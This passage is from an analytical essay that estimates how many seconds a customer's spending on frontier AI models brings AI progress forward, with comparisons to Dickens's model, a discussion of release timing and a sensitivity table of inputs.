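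A purchase of $1 billion a year is probably too large to treat like an ordinary bill. A discount would lower the share of revenue left after serving costs, but a long contract could make the developer confident enough to order more chips, which would raise pass-through. If the buyer is Meta, some of the money might otherwise have paid for Meta's own frontier research.

The time saved also depends on where a builder buys access. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners around half of the gross margin on the Claude requests they serve, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With a gross margin of 80%, Anthropic would keep 40 cents of each dollar, and $1 million would save about 11 seconds instead of 21. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, so buying them there adds nothing directly to OpenAI's revenue,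 though Microsoft may benefit.

These results are for the frontier as a whole. Polsia paid only Anthropic, which accounts for roughly $22 billion of the $85 billion of research compute. With the other inputs unchanged, Polsia's peak spending would bring Anthropic's progress forward by about 20 minutes. The world would get a given capability about 20 minutes sooner if Anthropic reached it first, and little or no sooner if a rival did. If Anthropic's chance of being first equals its share of research compute, about 26%, the average gain is again five minutes.

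### Comparison with Dickens's model

Dickens's model only estimates spending, but the last two links of the chain can convert that spending to time. With Dickens's middle inputs, $1 million of revenue raises total AI spending by one part in 75,000. If research compute rises by the same fraction, this saves about 80 seconds. Counting the customer's own money and using the updated spending total of $250 billion lowers the result to about 46 seconds. Varying the share of valuation that companies raise and spend across Dickens's range gives 33 to 58 seconds.

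The updated result is about twice the 21 seconds from the four-link chain. In Dickens's model, a dollar of revenue leads to $1.875 of spending. Research compute makes up about 34% of the $250 billion, so if extra spending is split the same way, 64 cents of the $1.875 go to research compute, compared with 30 cents in the chain. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how much outside money a dollar of revenue attracts and how much of the money pays for research.

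In the updated version of Dickens's model, a $240 subscription speeds up AI progress by about a hundredth of a second. Dickens decided to donate $240 a year to offset an effect of roughly this size.

### Delays and release dates

The estimate of 21 seconds divides extra research spending by the total for 2026, but some of the extra spending will come after 2026, because the pass-through of 0.4 covers two or three years. If a developer saves a payment for a year while total research spending quadruples, the payment makes up a quarter as large a share of the total. The time saved falls from 21 seconds to about 5, and to little more than 1 if spending quadruples again in a second year.

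Spending may grow more slowly than that. At OpenAI's threefold rate, a delay of one year would leave about 7 seconds.

Some delay is unavoidable. In its model of OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one and a half to six months after Nvidia records the sale. New data centres take longer. Whitfill and colleagues leave such delays out of their model, but note that training an AI takes time even after the developer has the chips. A developer that rents spare capacity could use some of the money within weeks.

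Growth in a customer's spending can make up for a delay before the money reaches research. If the spending quadruples every year and the delay is one year, $1 million in the first year eventually saves about 20 seconds.

The 21 seconds is an average. Developers release models on particular days, so a small improvement usually leaves the launch date unchanged but has a small chance of moving it by much more, as with large chip orders. For example, if a developer launches models on only one day a week, and releases each model on the first such day after it is good enough, an improvement worth 21 seconds has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of bringing the launch forward by a week.

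Some launches have a fixed date, perhaps because of a conference or a rival's announcement. Extra research compute then makes the model very slightly better at launch. Users get some abilities one release earlier, so the extra compute still saves time on average.

The expected saving shrinks when something other than capability holds a model back. If a developer has a model ready but is waiting for safety tests that end on a fixed date, finishing the model a minute earlier saves no time. Such delays can easily last longer than the time one customer saves. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on some of its models in August 2026 was more than 50 times as long as the six hours saved by a customer spending $1 billion.

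### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time for a customer with $1 million of net spending in one year, keeping the others at their middle values. When all inputs are at their middle values, the estimate is 21 seconds saved. This middle estimate includes no delay and no extra effect from the loop between revenue and better models.

| Input | Range | Time saved | High result ÷ low result |
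|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 53 seconds | 10 |
| Elasticity of effective compute to research compute | 0.2 to 1.5 | 9 to 64 seconds | 7.5 |
| Delay before the money reaches research | One year to none | 5 to 21 seconds | 4 |
| Multiplier from the revenue loop | 1 to 2 | 21 to 43 seconds | 2 |
| Total research compute | $115 billion to $60 billion | 16 to 30 seconds | 1.9 |
| Share left after serving | 0.5 to 0.9 | 14 to 26 seconds | 1.8 |
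| Growth of effective compute | 20 to 7.6 times a year | 19 to 27 seconds | 1.5 |

The result depends most on pass-through and the elasticity. Total research compute and the share left after serving, which company accounts help us estimate, each change the result by less than a factor of two.

Without the delay and the loop, the lowest values together give about one second and the highest give nearly six minutes. The five remaining inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs are independent with logarithms that follow bell curves, the combined 90% range is roughly 4 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, pass-through contributes about half of the variance, the elasticity about two fifths, and the other three inputs together less than a tenth.

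Under the same assumptions, saving a day takes between about $800 million and $20 billion of annual spending. The mean time saved is about 1.6 times the median, compared with 14 times in Dickens's model, so unlikely extreme cases affect the average less here.

The range covers only cases in which extra revenue speeds up research, because no combination of values in the table can produce a negative effect. Extra revenue would slow research if serving customers took enough chips away from researchers.

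How much of the spending is new to frontier developers can matter as much as pass-through. If 90% of a $1 million bill would have reached them through other products, the time saved drops from 21 seconds to 2.

The ranking changes if the bill grows with research spending. Under d ÷ g, the research elasticity affects only how quickly the saving arrives. After five years in which spending grows fourfold each year, an elasticity of 0.2 gives 75% of the full saving and an elasticity of 0.8 gives nearly all of it. Pass-through matters as much as before, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 increases the eventual saving from 20 seconds to more than three minutes.

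Developers have started to publish some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how developers allocate their compute and provides a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Such reports would make the estimate of total research compute more accurate, but they wouldn't show what a developer would have done with less revenue. Knowing total research compute exactly would narrow the combined range only from about 25-fold to 23-fold, while knowing pass-through exactly would narrow it to about ninefold.
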